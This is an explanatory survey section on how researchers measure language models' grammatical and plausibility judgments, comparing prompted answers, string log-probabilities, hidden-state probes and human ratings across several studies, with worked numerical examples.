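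Prompting a small model doesn't always give worse results than measuring log-probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". In Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, prompting scored higher than log-probability in nearly every comparison, and larger Qwen2 models weren't consistently better. But the log-probability measure compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" as continuations, and the first has an extra word. The paired-choice prompts also listed the implied sentence as option 1, so a model that favored option 1 would score higher. The Yes/No results are better evidence because they compare the probability of Yes for the two sentences.

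### Stress placement in 17 models

In October 2026, Pasternak reported cases in which paired choice beat string probability by a wide margin. The study tests whether models can identify which word to stress. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are acceptable alone, so the right choice depends only on the context. The 282 pairs cover six situations.

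| Situation | Pairs | Context | Better sentence | Worse sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | A pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR | Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar |
| Answer to a question | 50 | The question about Phil's book | Stress on SENATOR | Stress on BOOK |
| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer got a bonus | The JUNIOR engineer got a bonus, too | The junior engineer got a BONUS, too |
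| "Mostly" or "usually" | 40 | Dolly generally pays cash for rugs | Dolly mostly uses CASH to buy rugs | Dolly mostly uses cash to buy RUGS |
| Denial | 40 | Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one | Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt | Sarah didn't buy the green SHIRT |
| Contrast after a denial | 50 | A statement that Sandy did not unlock a door | The door is still LOCKED | The same sentence with stress on DOOR |

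Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways: capitals, HTML underlining, and bold, italics and emphasis, each in both HTML and Markdown (a simple formatting language). This gave 2,256 pairs. The 17 instruction-tuned models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

For string probability, the context usually went in the user's turn and the scored sentence in the assistant's turn. The measure therefore shows how likely the model is to write the sentence as a reply. The paired-choice and Yes/No prompts each had two wordings, and Pasternak scored both types from margins.

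String probability was above chance in every model and beat both kinds of prompt in the smaller ones. Prompts generally improved with size, and paired choice usually did better than Yes/No. In the larger models, paired choice significantly beat string probability in 5 of the 34 combinations of model and wording. Four of those five involved Gemma 4 models, where the lead was wide. The highest score was 95.3%, from paired choice with Gemma 4 31B. That model scored 91.7% with the other wording, and its paired choices beat string probability in all six situations. Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3% with one wording. Song and colleagues had already found that prompts did slightly better than string probability on grammar in models with about 70 billion parameters, but the leads here were much larger and came from smaller models.

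When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some stress patterns sound more natural regardless of context. The models scored much higher with context, so this can't be the main reason they succeeded.

### Why paired choice might win

Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise a word unless the conversation already contains emphasis, and none of the contexts did. This reluctance could distort a comparison of string probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each sentence. In a prompt, the marked sentence is part of the input, so it no longer matters whether the model would have written it. A paired-choice prompt also shows both sentences, which makes it clear that the question is about where the stress falls.

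The reluctance has to be uneven to cause errors. Both sentences in a pair contain one stressed word, so a general reluctance lowers both probabilities and largely cancels. Let q(senator) and q(book) be the probabilities that the model stresses each word. When both are small, the difference between the sentences is roughly

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ log q(senator) − log q(book)

Suppose, for illustration, that the good sentence, with stress on "senator", has a probability of 0.02, and the wrong one, with stress on "book", has a probability of 0.005. The difference in log-probability is 1.39 in favour of the good sentence. If training makes both sentences 100 times less likely, the difference is still 1.39. But if it makes the good sentence 100 times less likely and the wrong one only 10 times less likely, the probabilities become 0.0002 and 0.0005. The difference is then −0.92, so the wrong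 sentence now scores higher. Capitals could easily have uneven effects like this, because some words appear in capitals far more often than others.

To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the standard markers with ten random ones, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Models should be even less likely to write these, so performance should drop more with string probability than with paired choice. It did in nearly every model, and the number of combinations in which paired choice was significantly better rose from 5 to 12.

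Part of this difference could arise because string probability started with higher accuracy in many models and so had more accuracy to lose. But paired choice still lost less after Pasternak's statistical analysis adjusted for accuracy with the standard markers. It also lost less in four of the five combinations where it had started ahead. This is good evidence that paired choice is more robust to unusual markers.

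It is weaker evidence for reluctance as the cause. Random symbols also add tokens that are hard to predict, and their probabilities may depend on the neighbouring words. Seeing both sentences together could help, because the contrast shows what the strange symbols do. Yes/No prompts also put the sentence in the input, but they show only one sentence, and their accuracy fell to about chance. That suggests the comparison matters more than the move from output to input, as Pasternak acknowledges. A more direct test would put a stressed word in the context, so that further emphasis was no longer unexpected. If reluctance is the cause, string probability should then recover.

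### Lettered answers on ordinary text

Comparing log-probabilities can work better than asking for an answer even when the text has no strange markup. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared lettered answers with log-probabilities in 22 models. One of their tests, HellaSwag, is close to a plausibility judgment because it asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short description. Without examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 34.4% for lettered answers and 70.8% for the endings' mean log-probabilities. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to training, in which models learn to continue text.

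The results for individual models are more varied, especially once the prompt includes an example. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Letter, no example | Letter, one example | Log-probability, no example | Log-probability, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.8 | 36.0 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.3 | 77.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.9 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 44.9 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
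| Mistral Small 24B, base | 25.2 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, instruction-tuned | 86.3 | 93.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 |

One worked example raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy when answering with a letter from near chance to 87.0%, while its log-probability score barely changed. A single example can't have taught the model which events are plausible, so the low score must have come from the format. This is some of the clearest evidence that task demands can hide a model's judgment about which events are plausible.

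With one example, lettered answers beat log-probabilities in 7 of the 22 models: the tuned Mistral Small and all six Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. For the tuned Mistral Small, lettered answers were more accurate even without an example. They were also more accurate on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, by 85.0% to 83.2%. The low probability that models give unusual text can't easily explain these results, since the right endings are ordinary English. But the endings differ in length and wording, which puts log-probabilities at a disadvantage that good minimal pairs would remove.

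Benchmark developers already allow for model strength. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that supports scoring smaller base models by the probability of each answer's text and stronger ones by answer letter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, applies the standard to most of its multiple-choice tests by scoring each model both ways and keeping the better result. In a plausibility study, keeping only the better score would hide any disagreement between the measures, so the researcher should publish both.

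### Familiar and invented words

A third way to make text unusual is to use invented words. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, applied surprisal and paired choice to the same items, first with familiar words and then with invented ones. They used only one of the two measures on most of their models. They used both on GPT-4o-mini, but they calculated its "surprisal" from the probabilities of the answers A and B, so it doesn't measure the surprisal of the sentences themselves. The closest comparison of the two measures is between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored by surprisal, and its instruction-tuned version, scored by paired choice.

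One experiment tests something close to plausibility. People readily use a container's name for its contents, as in "Mary drained the bottle", but rarely do the reverse, as in "Mary broke the wine". In the version with invented words, four sentences first establish that a "glempkit" is a container or that a "tropmir" is a substance. To pass, the model must then favour "he sipped the glempkit" over "he chipped the tropmir".

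Another experiment tested whether the model follows a convention of English. Speakers say "the sleeping cat", but they say "the cat that was asleep" rather than "the asleep cat". For each adjective, Bonial and colleagues recorded whether the model favoured the version with the adjective before the noun. They then subtracted the rate for ordinary adjectives from the rate for adjectives like "asleep". A negative difference means that the model follows the convention.

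| Test | Base Llama, surprisal | Tuned Llama, paired choice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for contents, familiar words | 80% | 74% | 100% (expected) |
| Container for contents, invented words | 65% | 53% | 94% |
| Gap for words like "asleep", familiar | −5.0 points | −27.5 points | −58 points |
| Gap for words like "asleep", invented | +55.0 points | −7.5 points | −26 points |

On containers, the two measures agree in direction, and both scores fall when the words are new. The surprisal score is 12 points higher, as the theory of task demands predicts for a model of this size, but with 60 pairs that difference could easily be chance. Larger models did better by either measure. Qwen3 32B scored 85% by surprisal, and GPT-5.4 scored 75% by paired choice.

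The measures part on the adjectives. With familiar words, surprisal almost always favoured the version with "that was", for "asleep" and "sleeping" alike, which left hardly any gap. Bonial and colleagues explain that the longer version provides more context before the adjective. Their score is also based on an average over tokens, so easily predicted words such as "that was" may lower it. They call the result a measurement floor and use a graded score to get around it:

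extra penalty = [S(the asleep cat) − S(the cat that was asleep)] − [S(the sleeping cat) − S(the cat that was sleeping)]

S is the surprisal of the sentence containing each phrase. The advantage of the longer version appears in both brackets, so it cancels. The extra penalty for words like "asleep" was 3.07 for the base Llama and 2.81 for Qwen3 32B, so both models had learned the restriction. Counting only which version was more probable had hidden this, just as looking only at a row of Yes answers can hide informative margins.

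With invented words such as "asneld" (modelled on "asleep") and "blelming" (modelled on "sleeping"), surprisal shows a large gap in the wrong direction, while paired choice shows little or no restriction in any model. Spelling may partly explain the surprisal gap, because "blelming", unlike "asneld", looks like a verb form that fits well after "was". If so, the gap reflects the word's ending and is weak evidence about the restriction.

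A model can recognise the category and still fail the paired choice. When Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly whether each invented adjective belonged to the restricted class, it classified 39 of 40 correctly. But in the paired choices, it put the restricted words before the noun 10 points more often than the others. The answers to two questions about the same words can therefore conflict with each other as well as with surprisal.

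### Plausible events in odd wording

Pasternak's explanation should extend to plausibility mainly when the wording is odd on one side of the pair. In the framework from the first section, string probability depends on the message and on how the speaker words it. If each sentence expresses one message, the difference is

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ [log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)] + [log P(s₁ | m₁) − log P(s₂ | m₂)]

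In another invented example, a plausible message has a log-probability of −20 and an implausible one −26. If their wordings are equally ordinary, the second bracket is zero and the plausible sentence scores 6 higher. But if the plausible sentence has a rare wording that lowers its log-probability by 12, and the implausible one has a common wording that lowers it by 4, the totals are −32 and −30, so the implausible sentence scores higher. Given a paired-choice prompt, the model could still choose the plausible event if it is strong enough to handle the question.

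If both sentences in a pair share the odd wording, most of its effect on their log-probabilities should cancel when the two are compared. Hu and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a grammar pair are correlated, but less strongly when the sentences differ more in meaning. Plausibility pairs differ in meaning by design, so the effect may cancel less completely than it does for grammar pairs.

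The Ukrainian study contains a natural example of one-sided oddness. Standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone by name, so a man called Oleh is addressed as "Olezhe", but many people just say "Oleh". On average, the 19 models gave the standard form the higher string probability in only 15.3% of these pairs. The instruction-tuned Lapa did so in 58%. Lapa's paired-choice accuracy on the whole test was 0.986, which allows at most 20 errors, so it must have chosen correctly in at least 93% of the 300 name pairs. Most of the other models did badly on the names by both measures, and the average for paired choice was 32.5%.

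This example also shows that the measures can capture different things. The prompt was about which sentence follows the standard, while string probability reflects what people write. The same difference arises with plausibility, where the prompt is about events.

A researcher could test the extension by varying plausibility and wording independently. "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" would each also have an oddly worded version, such as "Released by the archer was the arrow". If Pasternak is right, string probability should lose little accuracy when both sentences are oddly worded, but much more when only the plausible one is. Paired choice in a large model should lose little accuracy in either case.

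## Whether an answer reports the model's own probabilities

Suppose a model gives "arrow" a far higher probability than "interview" and, when asked, also chooses the arrow sentence as the more plausible one. Its answer may depend on the same information as its probabilities, or it may depend on something else the model has learned, such as descriptions of archery, and match the probabilities only because both are right. Items where the model's probabilities are unusual help distinguish these cases. For example, if a model gives "The actor won the battle" a higher probability than "The actor won the award", it should choose the battle if its answers report its probabilities.

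Song and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2025. They define introspection as a model's having access to its own probabilities that another model would lack. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no extra training for the task.

### How the test works

1. For each minimal pair, calculate the difference between the log-probabilities that model A gives the two sentences.
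2. Ask model A about the same pair and calculate its answer margin, averaged over both orders of the options.
3. Correlate A's answer margins with A's own log-probability differences across all the pairs.
4. Correlate A's answer margins with the log-probability differences of every other model, B.
5. Check whether the correlation in step 3 is higher than those in step 4, allowing for how similar A and B are.

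The last step matters because a model's answers and its probabilities both come from the same training. A's answers could match A's probabilities better than they match a very different model's, even if A has no special access to its own. The fairest comparison is with a near-identical model. OLMo 2 includes several versions at both 7 and 13 billion parameters that were trained on the same data in different random orders, so each version has near-identical models to compare it with.

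These invented correlations show three possible results for A's answers.

| Probabilities compared with A's answers | Answers carry no information | Informative, no introspection | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| A's near-twin's | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An unrelated model's | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

### Results on grammar

The first experiment used 1,048 grammar pairs and eight prompts. Five prompts showed both sentences and three showed only one. Some asked which sentence was more acceptable, while others came closer to asking for the model's probabilities, as in "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

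All the models scored above chance on both measures. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when scored by log-probability, and larger ones were more accurate when prompted. The boundary is rough, since Song and colleagues' regression puts the crossover closer to 14 billion.

Although both measures were accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate measures would reach by chance:

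κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The models' kappa was around 0.25. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability right | 68 | 12 |
| Log-probability wrong | 12 | 8 |

Each measure is right 80% of the time, and they agree on 76 of the 100 pairs. Two unrelated measures with the same accuracy would agree on 68, because both would be right on 64 pairs and both wrong on 4. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The answers are right on 12 of the 20 pairs where log-probability is wrong.

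For the introspection test, Song and colleagues kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right reveals little about any one of them. On these pairs, the correlation between answers and log-probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. This is partly because of the selection. The regression results imply that a model's answers correlated with its own log-probabilities at an average of 0.13 on the selected pairs and 0.38 on the full set.

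A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models, and not significantly better than those of other models in its family. Correlations with the probabilities of unrelated models were only 0.03 lower. After the adjustment for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than those of other models, which is the opposite of what introspection would predict.

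### Results on word prediction

Judging grammar may be an unusually hard way for a model to report its own probabilities, so the second experiment used single words. Each item had an unfinished text and two possible last words of similar frequency. In one text, Van Gogh declares his love to a woman and proposes, and the options are "marriage" and "fielder". These items test something closer to plausibility than the grammar pairs do, although in some the wrong word also breaks the grammar.

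The items included 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 from news articles published after most of the models' training data ended. Another 2,000 had no right answer because their texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words. Any link between a model's answers and its own probabilities should be easier to see on these 2,000, since the models have no shared right answer to agree on.

The OLMo models provide the closest comparison. The table shows how strongly a model's answers correlate, on average, with its own log-probabilities and with those of the other OLMo models.

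| Items | Other OLMo models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 selected pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Song and colleagues conclude that the models' answers contain real information about language, but they find no evidence that the models have privileged access to their own probabilities.

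### How much the null result shows

This is a null result, meaning that the researchers looked for an effect and didn't find one. They acknowledge that larger or closed models might show it. There is also a problem with the comparison between near-twins. Suppose A's answers were nothing but a noisy report of A's own probabilities. Then, for any other model B,

corr(A's answers, B's probabilities) = corr(A's answers, A's probabilities) × corr(A's probabilities, B's probabilities)

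If A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.36, and those probabilities correlate with its twin's at 0.98, the answers should correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.353. The advantage for A's own probabilities would be only 0.007, about the size of the differences in the table. The twins are so alike that the test could easily miss a model that does report its own probabilities. The OLMo models in the study were small base models, which tend to be poor at answering questions. The models with at least 70 billion parameters had no near-twins.

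Adjusting for similarity doesn't solve this. In the formula, the correlation falls in direct proportion to similarity, so the adjustment would also remove the advantage.

Models that differ more from A provide better evidence. For an unrelated model whose probabilities correlate with A's at 0.5, the formula predicts half of A's own correlation, or about 0.07 on the selected grammar pairs. The fitted regression gives 0.13, the same as for A. The answers therefore follow something the models share, perhaps how obvious each error is, more than they follow one model's peculiarities. This makes them unlikely to be only a noisy report of the model's own probabilities, but they could still partly depend on those probabilities.

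### Other tests of self-report

Studies of other kinds of self-report have mixed results. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT and Gemini models whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said "high" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour on various tests from a record of their past behaviour. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.28 for a different model given the same record.

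Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found the opposite. One of their tasks asks a model to name, for example, the fifth word of the reply it would write to a prompt, without writing the reply. Across four such tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.02). The comparison didn't include near-identical models, so similarity could explain some of the advantage. A model predicting its own next words is also doing a different task from judging a sentence someone else wrote.

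Examining the model's internals could provide evidence that correlations can't. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a buyer of washing machines cares about noise. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those preferences as numbers. Early in training, the choices already followed the hidden preferences well (correlation 0.82), but the stated preferences matched the choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, the correlation between stated preferences and choices reached 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe its preferences.

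Atkinson and colleagues then measured which of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two patterns of importance had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. A similar analysis of plausibility could test whether the components that make "arrow" more probable than "interview" also affect the model's answer to a question about the two sentences.

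### Competence and performance

If answers and probabilities come partly from different sources, it is unclear which one shows what the model has learned. Linguists have long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion. For example, many readers fail to understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" at first because it strains their memory, but they can often work it out with more time.

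Hu and Levy suggest that if models have a similar distinction between competence and performance, string probability corresponds to the first and replies to prompts to the second. They were responding to Katzir (2023), who argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that models have no such distinction and that "their behavior directly reflects their competence". Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in a sentence like the one above. It failed, and did no better when he told it to think longer. He concluded that its knowledge was at fault. His lecture slides from January 2026, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, still describe models' errors as errors of competence.

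Hu and Levy reply that models often do recover when the prompt contains examples or lets them reason first. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on lettered answers, for instance, jumped after a single example. Katzir could respond that the example changes the input and that the model's probabilities for each input are fixed. But competence would then be specific to each prompt, and a failure on one prompt would be weak evidence about whether the model has learned what archers release.

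Katzir also makes a claim that is easier to test, which is that any judgment a model makes about whether a sentence is good is based on likelihood. A model does choose the answer "1" or "2" by its likelihood, but the likelihood of the answer is different from the likelihood of the sentence. If the sentence's likelihood decided the answer, the two measures should agree much more often than a kappa of 0.25 indicates.

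Hu and Levy's proposal fits the smaller models, whose answers are less accurate than their probabilities. It has more trouble with the larger ones. Suppose the answers copy the choice made by log-probability, except that random errors reverse a share f of them. If log-probability has accuracy a, the accuracy of the answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1)

Answers that copy the log-probability ranking with random errors are less accurate than log-probability itself whenever log-probability is better than chance. In the example with 100 pairs, the two measures disagree on 24, so the copied answers would be right 66% of the time, compared with 80% for log-probability. Random errors therefore can't explain why prompting is more accurate in large models. Errors concentrated on pairs with nearly equal log-probabilities could explain it if log-probability's own mistakes were mostly on those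 pairs. A simpler explanation is that the answers use information that string probability lacks or obscures.

One can accept this and still give string probability a special place. In Hu and colleagues' framework, string probability reflects more than grammar, so it is an imperfect measure of competence. On this weaker version of the proposal, string probability is still evidence of competence, but a higher score on a prompt is not paradoxical.

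### Production and comprehension

Pasternak gives the two measures equal standing. A language model has to interpret the text it receives and produce text that follows, and it may use different knowledge for each. String probability tests something like production, and a prompt that contains the sentence tests something like comprehension. The two measures don't have to match, so both can be accurate while disagreeing on many items, as Song and colleagues found.

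The proposal fits the results well, but few results could contradict it. If the measures agreed closely, one could still say that production and comprehension used the same knowledge. The two also overlap more than their names suggest. To give "arrow" a high probability, the model first has to interpret "The archer released the", and in a whole-sentence score each word is input for all the words after it.

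Pasternak also considers a less favourable reading, in which the knowledge behind the answers is merely factual, like knowing a recipe for bread. A model could then judge grammar from what it has read about grammar, and its answers would tell us little about how it uses language. This worry is serious for grammar but less so for plausibility, because the fact that archers release arrows is part of what the researcher wants to test. A model that can only state this fact when asked still has relevant knowledge, even if that knowledge has little effect on the text it writes.

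### Reading the hidden states

A third measure uses the model's hidden states instead of string probabilities or answers. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token and later uses to derive the next-token distribution. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to detect whether the state contains particular information.

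Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this for grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and damaged each one by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions using the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. Its score for a sentence is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state:

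score(s) = w · h(s) + b

Here h(s) is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers then tested the probe on three collections of sentences that linguists wrote or selected, which contain much subtler errors. The table compares the probe with the mean log-probability for two of the six base models. It shows 95% confidence intervals, or a single value where both ends round to the same number.

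| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, log-probability | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Gemma 2 9B, log-probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on minimal pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |

On BLiMP, the probe's advantage over string probability is larger by AUC, which doesn't pair the sentences, than on minimal pairs. The probe recovers a distinction between good and bad sentences that string probability largely obscures, and that distinction still partly holds when the sentences differ in message and wording. On pairs that test omitted words, however, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models.

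The grammar probe's scores had correlations of 0.09 to 0.47 with log-probability, depending on the model and the test. Adding log-probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its performance. The hidden states do contain information about string probability, since a second probe could predict much of the variation in string probability from them.

The result reverses for plausibility. Wang and colleagues applied the grammar probe to three sets of plausibility pairs, including the archer set and the pairs in which two nouns swap roles, and it did substantially worse than log-probability. A good grammar probe should do worse here, because both sentences in each pair are grammatical. The hidden states may still contain information about plausibility. To find out, a researcher would have to train a probe on plausible and implausible sentences and test it on new pairs with different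 words, so that it couldn't just rely on word combinations from its training data.

These findings count against Katzir's claim that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. They also make it harder to equate grammatical competence with string probability, since the hidden states mark this difference more clearly. String probabilities and answers could both be performances that draw imperfectly on the distinction in the hidden states.

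The probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it when it writes text or answers a question. Wang and colleagues found the probe more accurate than a Yes/No prompt with worked examples, for every model on every test. But these were base models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the answers of larger, instruction-tuned models depend on the information the probe finds.

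## Comparing model scores with human judgments

Human judgments are the standard for both measures, but a model can match them in some respects and not others. Suppose people rate the arrow sentence 6.5 out of 7 on average and the interview sentence 2. A model that scores the arrow sentence higher agrees with them about the pair. But it may also score the interview sentence as high as sentences that people rate 5, or rate it 2 on every run even though individual people's ratings range from 1 to 4. Researchers need to decide which kind of agreement matters before they choose a statistic.

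### What counts as a match

Most of the tests so far use pair accuracy, which ignores the size of the model's preference. It also requires a right answer for every pair, and people's average ratings sometimes contradict the intended answer, as they do in 5% of the pairs where two people swap roles.

A correlation with mean ratings takes account of how plausible each sentence is. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. (Neither is defined for a model that always gives the same answer.) Both ignore the units, so a model whose ratings are all two points too high can still have a correlation of 1. To predict the ratings themselves, the researcher maps the model's scores onto the human scale:

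predicted rating = α + β × model score

The researcher estimates α and β from sentences that people have rated, then tests the prediction on other rated sentences. The score can be a log-probability or a rating from the model. A straight line tends to fit log-probabilities badly at the bottom of the scale, because the lowest possible rating is 0 or 1, while log-probabilities have no lower limit.

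People also differ from one another, and a researcher may want to know whether a model's answers vary as much as theirs. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of ratings would have to move to become the other. For two sets of n ratings, sort each from lowest to highest and average the differences:

distance = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − hᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the model's i-th lowest rating and hᵢ is the people's i-th lowest rating. Suppose five people rate the likelihood of an event at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 out of 100, and the model's five ratings are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. Both means are 50, but the distance between the two sets of ratings is 16.8.

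Wasserstein distance and correlation can rank models differently. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) had five models choose the more acceptable sentence in 1,184 pairs, 50 times each, and compared the results with those of 307 people. They grouped the pairs by grammatical phenomenon. With their first prompt, GPT-OSS 120B had the second-smallest Wasserstein distance from people (0.021) but the lowest correlation with them (0.63). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest distance (0.042) but the second-highest correlation (0.79).

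This distance compares the two sets of accuracy rates without matching them by phenomenon. People had the most trouble with sentences that omit words, while the models had the most trouble with what words like "himself" can refer to. A model could therefore have a distance of zero and still be wrong about different things than people are. The distance also increases when a model is more accurate than people. Claude chose the expected sentence nearly every time, while people did so about 93% of the time. Whether that counts for or against Claude depends on whether the researcher wants a model that is right or one that resembles people.

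### How well people agree with each other

No model can match human ratings perfectly, because the ratings would change somewhat with different participants. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. For mean ratings, they usually estimate it from split-half reliability. They divide the participants at random into two groups, average each group's ratings of each sentence, and correlate the two sets of averages.

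This correlation, r, is lower than the true ceiling because each average uses only half the participants. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full average:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The full average still contains some noise, so even a model that predicted everyone's true average exactly would have a correlation of only √reliability with the measured ratings. If r is 0.868, the reliability is 0.929 and the ceiling is 0.964. A model with a correlation of 0.85 is therefore further from the ceiling than a comparison with 0.868 would suggest.

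When people choose between two sentences, a researcher can estimate a ceiling for model accuracy by predicting each participant's choices from everyone else's. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) did this with 100 people and nine older models in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. When they paired sentences from Reddit at random, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers then selected pairs on which two models disagreed, and six of the models fell significantly below the ceiling. A model can therefore come close to the ceiling just because the items are easy.

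Golan and colleagues asked people which sentence they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. This is close to what string probability measures, but differs from asking which event is more plausible. Even so, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher log-probability (−32.26) than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" (−50.72), while all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a video-game character, so GPT-2's ranking may correctly reflect how often people write such things online.

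The researchers also replaced words in natural sentences to produce odd ones to which a model assigned at least as high a probability. People generally preferred the originals, and all nine models scored below chance. The scores are low partly because the researchers looked for sentences that would expose errors, so the results show that such sentences exist, but not that they are common.

### The dispute over 80 sentences

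The best-known argument about comparing models with people concerns grammar. It began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) published *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight phenomena, half of them ungrammatical. They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct, for 2,400 answers in total.

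The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered Yes 74.7% of the time. These figures imply that they answered Yes to about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. No model was above chance on the ungrammatical sentences. text-davinci-003, which answered Yes most often (89.1%), was nearly perfect on grammatical sentences and very poor on ungrammatical ones.

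The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the majority answer. But this instability didn't cause the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's majority answer, the share of Yes answers rose to 85.0%, so the random variation had made the bias toward Yes look smaller than it was.

Eighty people judged the same sentences, ten people per phenomenon. Each person also saw every sentence ten times. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more accurate and more stable with repetition. People can remember a sentence they judged a few minutes earlier, so comparing their stability with the models' is less fair than comparing their accuracy.

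The experiment shows that these three models were poor judges of grammar when asked this question. The answers alone can't show Dentella and colleagues' stronger claim, that the models are "not sensitive to the violations" in the ungrammatical sentences. The models accepted more of the grammatical sentences than the ungrammatical ones, and the researchers recorded only the text of the answers, not how strongly the models favored one answer over the other.

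In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied by measuring probabilities. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the feature being tested, then checked which of the two had the higher string probability. The two davinci models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. In the original experiment, people judged only 47.1% of the centre-embedding sentences correctly.

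This is strong evidence that the models had learned most of the distinctions, and it is consistent with the finding that they answered badly. However, the comparison with human judgments involves two different tasks, because people judged the sentences one at a time.

In their letter, Hu and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly with people's answers. For each sentence, they subtracted its partner's surprisal from its own, then correlated the difference with the share of people who accepted the sentence. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so people were more likely to accept a sentence when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's.

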